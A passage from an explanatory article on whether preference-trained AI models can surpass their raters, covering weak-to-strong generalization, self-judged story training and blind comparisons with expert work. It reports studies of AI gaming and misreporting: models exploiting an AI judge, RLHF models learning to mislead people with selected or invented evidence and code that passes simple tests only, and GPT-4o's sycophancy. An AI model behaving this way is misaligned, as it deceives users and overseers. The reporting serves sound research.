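| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 |

A correlation of 0.5 is a modest requirement. Under the same assumptions, such a judge would pick the better of two random drafts only two times in three, a poor score on most tests of judge models. Each extra draft helps less than the one before, for the same reason that gains grow so slowly in the scaling law for preference data. But a developer can also train the model to write more like the chosen drafts, which raises the average quality of its drafts, and then repeat both steps.

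### Training on stories

Motwani and colleagues tested this on short fiction without any human preference data. They first checked whether a model can recognise stories better than those it usually writes. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, wrote several stories for each prompt, compared them in pairs and picked the one that won most often. A stronger model, GPT-5.2, preferred the picks to single stories even when Qwen3-4B chose from only two, and its preference grew with the number of stories.

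The researchers then used the same ability for training. For each prompt, the model wrote a group of stories, and a frozen copy of the original model compared every pair on a stated criterion, such as plot. Each story's reward was the share of the other stories it beat. The researchers began with one criterion and added another every 100 training steps. The newest criterion always had half the total weight.

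The researchers designed this schedule to stop the model from exploiting the judge. When they trained with a fixed list of criteria and absolute scores, the scores rose almost to the maximum, but the stories did not consistently improve. The stories became more repetitive, and a few contained stray words in other languages. Similarly, when they trained on a single criterion, the stories kept improving on that criterion, but their overall quality peaked at around 100 steps and then declined.

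Three professional annotators preferred stories from the model trained with the full method over those from the original model 70.5% of the time. GPT-5.2 preferred them 73.9% of the time on one benchmark. Training also narrowed the gap to larger models, raising Qwen3-4B's win rate against a model twice its size from 12.1% to 40.0%.

Comparing stories in pairs seems to have mattered more than adding criteria gradually. The win rate on the same benchmark was 69.6% with paired comparisons and a fixed list of criteria, and 55.7% with absolute scores and criteria added gradually. Not all the evidence shows improvement. Claude 4.5 Opus preferred the trained model's stories to the original model's in 59.2% of direct comparisons, but gave them slightly lower marks, 40.0 against 40.8 out of 100.

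The trained model became a better writer than the original model, which served as its judge. The annotators' preference matters because they had no part in the training, so the model could not have learned to exploit their particular weaknesses. But they compared its stories with those of a small model, so their preference is weak evidence of how it would fare against expert writers. The result also does not show that the trained model learned to judge stories better than the original model did.

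### From a weak teacher to a strong student

To beat the consensus of its raters, a model must be right where most of them are wrong. It might manage this if it already knows more than they do and uses their labels mainly to work out what they are asking for. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues tested this idea at OpenAI in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), using a small model in place of the human raters.

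They trained a weak model on correct labels and had it label new examples, mistakes included. They then trained a much stronger model, the student, on the weak model's labels. For comparison, they trained another copy of the strong model on correct labels. Their measure is the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (student − weak teacher) / (strong model with correct labels − weak teacher)

If the teacher scores 60% and the strong model trained on correct labels scores 80%, a student that scores 70% has recovered half the gap between them, while one that just copied its teacher would recover none.

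On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when it learned from a model at the level of GPT-2, a far weaker predecessor. When Burns and colleagues also rewarded GPT-4 for confidence in its own answers, even those that contradicted the weaker model's labels, typical recovery rose to nearly 80%. EleutherAI, a research group, tested several such modifications and found possible signs of consistent improvement only from a similar confidence reward.

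The result was much weaker for reward models, the task closest to learning from subjective judgments. Students trained to predict the preferences in ChatGPT's training data usually recovered only about 10% of the gap, and almost never more than 20%. Recovery rose by 10 to 20 percentage points when the student was first trained to generate the answers in the dataset, without data on which ones people preferred. It reached 30% to 40% when the researchers also stopped training at the best point, but they needed the correct labels to find that point, so a developer without them could not do the same.

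Disagreement among the test's labellers would not by itself explain the low figure, because random errors in test labels shrink the student's lead over the teacher and the full gap by the same proportion, so their ratio stays the same. Burns and colleagues list the difference between reward models and language tasks as an open question.

A more basic problem with treating the reward-model result as a test of beating people is that the "correct" labels were human preferences. Even a student that recovered the whole gap would have shown only that it could predict people's choices as well as a model trained directly on those choices, not that it could tell when people were wrong.

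### Why a student might ignore its teacher's errors

Burns and colleagues found that larger students copied their teachers' mistakes less often than smaller ones did, though they had the capacity to copy them all. A small model's errors may follow patterns that are unnatural and hard to learn for a larger model. With enough training, though, the student learns the errors anyway. When the student was much stronger than the teacher, its accuracy often rose and then fell during its first pass through the data.

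*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, a student beats its teacher by at least the amount by which they disagree. The reasoning is easiest to see with squared error. Suppose the correct answers lie within the range of patterns that the student can learn, and that any blend of two patterns in this range is also in it. If the student learns the pattern closest to the teacher's labels, then

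student's error ≤ teacher's error − disagreement between them

where all three are average squared differences. The student loses the part of the teacher's error that fits no pattern it can learn, and may keep the rest. The same paper also warns that excessive training overfits the weak labels.

Other theoretical work emphasises the student's prior knowledge. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) argues that random noise traps a student without earlier training, while a well-trained student starts close enough to the right answer to overcome even its teacher's systematic bias. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) gives a less hopeful account. In its model, the teacher's errors still limit how accurately the student learns the task being taught, and the student surpasses the teacher because it also keeps knowledge of other tasks. *An Active-Bottleneck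 Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) notes that earlier explanations all give the student a structural advantage, such as greater capacity, tighter constraints on what it learns or training that stops early, and examines whether the student needs one.

People's mistakes may be easier to copy than a small model's. A language model learns from an enormous amount of human writing before it sees any preference data, so it already represents what people tend to find convincing. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that this could make their results too optimistic, and that their students may have seen versions of the test tasks in earlier training. As a partial check on the second problem, they had AlexNet, an old image classifier, teach a newer model that had learned from images without labels. The student still did much better than AlexNet.

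Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, tested whether a student reward model's gains carry over to other preference datasets. They trained students with 8 billion parameters on labels from teachers with 1 to 1.7 billion. On new examples from the same dataset, the students often came close to models trained on human labels. On other datasets about the same quality, such as helpfulness, the gains were unstable. One student trained on HelpSteer3 slightly beat its teacher on that dataset, but was 2.6 percentage points worse than the teacher on Anthropic's helpfulness data, even with the researchers' remedy.

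That remedy penalises the student for moving its internal representation of an answer too far from the one it had before training. It gave the best or joint-best result in 41 of 60 comparisons. Le and colleagues interpret this as a sign that weak labels can pull the student towards the quirks of one dataset. The recovery measure they report is fragile, though. One student recovered 1,537.5% of the gap, which can happen when the teacher is almost as good as the strong model trained on human labels, because the measure then divides by a number close to zero.

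These studies show that a student can beat a single weak teacher, sometimes by a wide margin. They do not show a model trained on human preferences correcting an error that most people share. Convincing evidence would require questions with known answers that most raters get wrong, and a student that still answers them correctly after learning from those raters' labels.

### When training exploits what raters wrongly like

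The strongest reason for doubt is that training not only copies raters' errors but also searches for outputs that raters score highly, some of which score highly because of those errors. In the example of 16 drafts, suppose the rest of the half-accurate judge's preference is for a confident tone, which is unrelated to quality. The chosen draft will be 0.88 standard deviations above average in quality but 1.53 above average in confidence. If confidence beyond some point makes an answer misleading, continued selection will eventually do harm.

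*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) measured this effect on tasks with known correct answers. The researchers used ordinary RLHF to train one model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. They did not ask either model to mislead anyone. People then judged outputs from before and after training, with three minutes for each answer and ten for each program.

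| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Wrong judgments before | Wrong judgments after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general chatbot preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Questions, judgments of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% | 45.7% |

Correctness barely changed, so nearly all the extra approval was undeserved. After the model was trained on judgments of similar arguments, the judges did worse than chance at choosing between the two answers to each question. On questions the model got wrong both before and after this training, they accepted its answer 41.0% of the time before and 65.1% after. The trained model had learned to select or invent supporting evidence. The programming model wrote less readable code that passed simple tests but failed harder ones.

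In the programming experiment, Wen and colleagues rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests because people usually checked programs that way. The reward had a correlation of 0.59 with people's verdicts, compared with 0.63 between two people's verdicts. By that measure, the reward was almost as good as another person, but training on it produced programs that people trusted more and that worked no better.

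The time limits probably made the judges easier to mislead, since the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens. Both models were also small by current standards. But raters who produce preference data often work quickly too, and the judges had a financial incentive to be right.

### Flattery in GPT-4o

A similar problem reached ChatGPT's users in 2025. OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

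The update included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery. The company did not isolate the effect of the ratings, so they may not have been the main cause.

The checks before release show that a favourable consensus can prove little. The model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, but some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update because of the positive results from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

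More ratings of the same kind would not have helped, because the few testers who had doubts had noticed something that users' ratings did not reflect. OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

### Where taste is the only standard

We can test whether a program works regardless of what people think of it, but no such test shows which goldfish poem is better. If 80% of readers prefer the couplets and the rest prefer looser verse, neither group has made an error for a model to correct. A model can still do better than the consensus in a few narrower senses.

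One way a model could outdo its raters is by predicting what they will think later. Readers who choose the couplets at a glance may prefer the other poem after reading both aloud, or find a week later that it is the only one they remember. A model that learned to predict these later judgments could beat the majority's first impressions while still relying only on the readers' own standards. The GPT-4o episode suggests that the difference between first and later judgments can be large. To train such a model, a developer would have to collect the later judgments, which are slower and more expensive to get than a quick vote, and decide in advance which ones count.

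A model can also write a new poem that nearly all the raters prefer to any they have chosen before, but the evidence that it is better would still be their votes.

Finally, a model can give different readers different poems. A majority vote would give everyone the couplets, which please 80% of readers. If the model could identify the readers who prefer looser verse, it could give them that instead and please everyone.

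None of these makes the model an authority on taste. If readers have had time to reflect, know who the poem is for and still prefer the couplets by four to one, a model that ranks the looser poem first only matches the minority's preference.

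## Blind comparisons of AI work and expert work

If disagreement among raters capped the quality of a model's work, judges should keep preferring experts' work to the model's. Researchers can test this by asking judges to compare the two without telling them who made which. These judges also disagree with each other, so the value of the results depends on what we can conclude from a split vote.

### How much a divided vote can establish

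Suppose an AI model and a poet each write a poem on the same 1,000 subjects, and 1,000 readers each compare one pair. If 600 of them choose the AI's poem, the standard error, which measures how far such a result typically falls from the true average, is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 1,000) = 0.0155

or about 1.5 percentage points. Two standard errors either side of 60% gives a range of 57% to 63%, so readers on average clearly prefer the AI's poems. Yet if every pair split readers 60–40, two readers of the same pair would agree only 52% of the time.

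This calculation assumes that the votes are independent, and votes on the same pair usually aren't. An unusually good poem wins most of its votes, so the second vote on it partly repeats the first. If each pair receives m votes, and votes on the same pair have a correlation of ρ, then n votes are worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. The table applies this to 1,000 votes with ρ = 0.2.

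| How the researchers collect 1,000 votes | Equivalent independent votes | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| One vote on each of 1,000 pairs | 1,000 | 1.5 points |
| 20 votes on each of 50 pairs | 208 | 3.4 points |
| 1,000 votes on one pair | 5 | 22 points |

A thousand votes on one pair of poems would show which poem readers prefer, but almost nothing about AI poems in general. Votes from the same reader are also partly redundant, because they reflect the same tastes. If 20 readers cast 50 votes each, the result depends partly on how many of them happen to like rhyme.

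With two options, ρ roughly equals kappa, so extra votes on the same pair add less information when raters agree more. A large panel can therefore establish its average preference quite firmly even if its members rarely agree.

Early votes can also influence later ones. *UI-Bench* (2025), a test of AI tools that build apps and websites, cites an experiment in which a single early up-vote raised a post's final score by about 25%. Collecting more votes would not remove this bias, which is one reason the test relies on designers who judge blind.

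### Imitations of acclaimed authors

Chakrabarty and colleagues had their 28 trained readers write the human excerpts, paying $75 per excerpt and setting no time limit. The researchers chose 50 acclaimed authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie, and had three writers imitate each one. The instructions contained 20 passages by the author, a description of the author's style and a detailed summary of what the new excerpt should cover.

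In one condition, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro worked from the same instructions as the writers. In the other, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on the complete works of 30 living authors, one author at a time. They cut the books into short passages, had GPT-4o summarise each one, and trained the model to write the passage from its summary. The training data did not include the original passages that the writers and models were imitating.

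Three trained readers and about 20 general readers judged each pair. The table shows how often they chose the AI's excerpt.

| Readers | Prompted AI, closer to the author's style | Prompted AI, better written | Fine-tuned AI, closer to the author's style | Fine-tuned AI, better written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 29% | 27% | 74% | 58% |
| General | 51% | 57% | 80% | 70% |

The percentages for prompted AI are converted from the paper's odds ratios. Chakrabarty and colleagues report an odds ratio of 0.13 for trained readers' judgments of quality, and describe ratios of this size as six- to eight-fold preferences for human writing. This overstates the gap because they divide the odds of choosing the AI's excerpt by the odds of choosing the human's. Each is the inverse of the other, so the ratio is the square of the odds of choosing the AI's excerpt. A ratio of 0.13 means that 73% of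 votes went to the human excerpt, or slightly less than three for every vote for the AI's.

Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, instead counted the majority verdict of the three trained readers on each pair, which usually gives a more lopsided result than counting single votes. Human excerpts won 82.7% of pairs against prompted models, and AI excerpts won 62% after fine-tuning. Both figures are consistent with the judgments of quality rather than style, where the fine-tuned model's lead was much larger.

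Trained readers preferred the fine-tuned model's writing quality, but this result is less certain than it looks. They cast 270 votes on 90 pairs with a kappa of 0.67, so those votes carry about as much information as 115 independent ones. That puts the model's share of the vote between roughly 49% and 67%, a range that includes an even split. The researchers' own range, equivalent to about 52% to 63%, allows for repeated votes by the same reader but not for repeated votes on the same excerpts. General readers had a kappa of only 0.12, but their 1,890 votes are equivalent to about 560 independent ones, which gives a range of 66% to 74%. General readers therefore gave the more certain overall result, even though they barely agreed on individual pairs. All these ranges should be somewhat wider, because the 90 pairs contained only 30 different AI excerpts.

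Chakrabarty and colleagues also cite a blind quiz by *The New York Times* in which 54% of more than 86,000 readers preferred AI passages. With so many readers, chance can hardly explain the AI passages' lead in this quiz, but how far that lead extends to other AI writing depends on how many passages the newspaper used and how it chose them.

The gain from fine-tuning came from examples of good writing. The model learned to reproduce passages from published books, and this training used no human ratings of the model's own drafts. The experiment therefore shows that a developer can get around disagreement among raters when good examples exist, but not that a model can learn a high standard from contested ratings. The training still depended on earlier human judgments, because editors, prize juries and readers had made these authors' reputations and the researchers had chosen whom to imitate.

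Fine-tuning on examples seems to have removed habits that trained readers disliked. Pangram, a program that detects AI text, flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts and 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Trained readers were much less likely to choose prompted excerpts that Pangram scored as more likely to be AI-written, and clichés accounted for about 16% of that effect. General readers did not penalise such excerpts.

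The two conditions differed in more than fine-tuning. The prompted excerpts came from three models and covered 20 more authors. The models date from 2024, so the prompting results may not apply to current models.

### Professional tasks

GDPval tests a much wider range of work. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience created the tasks from their own jobs and produced the human version of each piece of work. Other experts then compared the human and AI versions blind. Patwardhan and colleagues ran each model three times on 220 tasks and had three experts grade each result, which gives 1,980 votes per model. Because each task receives nine of those votes, together they carry as much information as about 450 to 1,100 independent votes, if the experts' 71% agreement reflects a correlation of about 0.42.

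In the first results, from 2025, experts rated the work of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, as better than or equal to the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. By April 2026, the highest rate was 84.9%, for GPT-5.5. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026), which reports that figure, also gives 83.0% for GPT-5.4, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The announcement does not describe the graders. If OpenAI collected votes as before, the standard error for GPT-5.5 is between one and two percentage points, so its 1.9-point lead over GPT-5.4 may be due to chance.

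A score for wins or ties counts ties as well as wins, so it can be higher than the win rate. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, notes that the public leaderboard reports both the score and the win rate. A score of 84.9% means the professional's work was rated better in 15.1% of comparisons, and the rest were AI wins or ties.

Even so, the 71% agreement between experts did not prevent a model from matching or beating professionals in most comparisons. Agreement may have risen since Patwardhan and colleagues measured it on weaker models. If 85% of experts preferred the model's work in every comparison, two experts would agree 74.5% of the time. The scores don't show how much of the improvement came from people's ratings, since developers also train models on examples and on tasks with checkable answers.

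OpenAI's later announcements don't continue this series. *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports scores on GDPval-AA v2, a version run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, and the result tables in *GPT-6 Astra* contain no GDPval figure. According to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*, three AI models judge the work in this version, which uses the Elo scale from chess and sets human experts at about 1,000 points. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 1,748 and Claude Fable 5 scored 1,760.

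On an Elo scale, the expected share of wins, with a tie worth half, is

1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

GPT-5.5 scored 1,494 on GDPval-AA v2, 494 points above the experts, which implies that it would beat them 94% of the time. Its April score was lower, at 84.9%, even though that score counts every tie as a full win. The two tests ran the models differently, so AI judges' leniency may not fully explain the difference, but a high Elo score is not a substitute for experts' votes. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the current version of GDPval-AA fixes its scale to another AI model's score.

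Patwardhan and colleagues had already trained an automated grader to imitate the experts. It agreed with them 66% of the time, while they agreed with each other 71% of the time. With that level of agreement between experts, a perfect predictor could match one expert as much as 82% of the time, so the grader may have been up to 16 points below the best possible score. Running an automated grader on thousands more tasks would not remove its biases. The researchers still recommend human experts.

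Presentation seems to affect the experts' votes. Claude Opus 4.1 stood out for formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5, which scored lower overall, stood out for accuracy. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* reports that Claude won 14% of comparisons on plain text but 45% to 48% on spreadsheets, PDFs and slides. The types of task differed between formats, so appearance may not explain the whole gap. Layout is also part of a slide deck's quality, though it matters less in a financial model with a wrong formula.

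The grading wasn't perfectly blind. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the files but didn't change the content. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name, so some experts may have guessed which work came from AI.

### Advice and design

A blind vote is riskier for advice, because a client may not notice what an adviser has left out. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026) describes a client who moved out of her flat in August 2024 and asked whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. An AI agent correctly found that a sale on either date would qualify for a tax exclusion worth up to $250,000. It did not warn her that if the sale slipped past about the end of August 2027, she would no longer qualify. She could easily have preferred this answer to a longer one that included the warning, because it was accurate and addressed her question.

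Scoring work against an answer key avoids relying on the client's opinion. *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026) compared Claude Opus 5 with 12 junior accountants on four accounting tasks. The accountants averaged about 37%, and most of their attempts took between 30 minutes and three hours. Claude scored 100% on all 20 attempts and finished each in under ten minutes. This is strong evidence of skill on those tasks, and disagreement among raters hardly affects it. But the researchers had simplified the tasks and defined them clearly, so there was less need to spot problems the client hadn't raised. Surge AI and Barton's employer, Mercor, both sell data and expert work to AI developers.

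Blind votes by professional designers can show clear preferences between AI systems even when the panel is small. *Design Anything, Design at Scale* (2026) reports 1,019 comparisons on 185 tasks by 12 designers, who chose which set of designs they would hand to a client. They preferred the paper's own system, Design Anything, to OpenDesign in 82% of comparisons and to OpenAI's Codex in 70%. When it was compared with JarvisHub, they chose Design Anything 51% of the time and JarvisHub 37% of the time, and called the rest ties.

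To account for votes that share a task or designer, the analysis repeatedly draws random samples of the tasks and designers and recalculates the results each time. Some tasks and designers appear more than once in a sample, and others not at all. Both versions of Design Anything stayed above an even split. But all the competitors were AI systems, so these votes can't show how any of them compares with a human designer.

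In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested AI on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, including graphic design. They judged the results by what they would expect from a colleague, not by comparing them directly with human work. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. GPT-5.5, an earlier model, had scored 84.9% on GDPval, but GDPval compares a model's work with a professional's, so a model can win with work that meets only two thirds of an employer's requirements if the professional's version meets even fewer. The Epoch AI tasks also required models to gather context for themselves, while GDPval supplies it.

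### Experts and general readers as judges

When readers in the writing study compared human excerpts with prompted AI's, trained readers gave most of their quality votes to the human excerpts, while general readers gave most of theirs to the AI's. Chakrabarty and Dhillon compared the reasons given by trained readers and by a smaller group of 131 general readers. General readers mostly mentioned flow, clarity and emotional impact, often without explaining what produced them. Trained readers discussed narrative voice, characters' inner lives, imagery and syntax, and how these served the meaning.

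The argument for relying on trained readers is that they notice more and can point to what they noticed. A cliché may do little harm in a 400-word excerpt but become tiresome over a whole novel, so their objections may predict how other people would react to longer works. They also agreed with each other far more often, though that may partly reflect a taste they learned together. All 28 lived in the United States, most came from the same few writing programmes, and they were judging their colleagues' work against a machine's.

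General readers are closer to the people who buy books. If they enjoy a clear, flowing passage, they aren't wrong just because a specialist dislikes its syntax. A large panel can reveal a reliable average preference even when its members often disagree, so low agreement is a poor reason to ignore them. However, quick comparisons favour passages that are easy to like at first sight, and paid participants may read less closely than someone who chose the book.

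Who should judge the work depends on what it is for. An expert should judge whether tax advice is sound, because the client wouldn't know if it left out a deadline. For a story meant to entertain, the intended readers are better judges.

### What a win leaves unmeasured

A blind win means that a particular group of people preferred the work at the time they judged it. GDPval's experts spent over an hour on each comparison, but they did not have to run a business with the spreadsheet or defend the legal document in court. An error they missed might appear only months later. The experiments on misleading answers showed that people can come to approve of a model's work more often without the work becoming more correct.

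Pairwise votes are also a poor measure of originality across many outputs. A model could give every story the same satisfying twist and win each comparison, because no reader sees more than a few of the stories. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite research in which writers who used AI produced stories that were more alike. Researchers could detect this similarity by having readers compare ten stories from each source instead of one.

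Readers may also change their minds when they learn who wrote the text. Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed 21 of the 28 writers a few weeks after the judging and told them when they had preferred an AI excerpt. Many said they could no longer confidently tell good AI writing from human writing. Some questioned the criteria they had used, and some began to value writing for the process and intention behind it.

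Blind judging exists to remove prejudice, but a preference for human authors may not be prejudice. Someone who reads a memoir may reasonably care whether anyone lived through the events. Chakrabarty and colleagues did not test whether readers would still prefer the excerpts if they knew an AI had written them.
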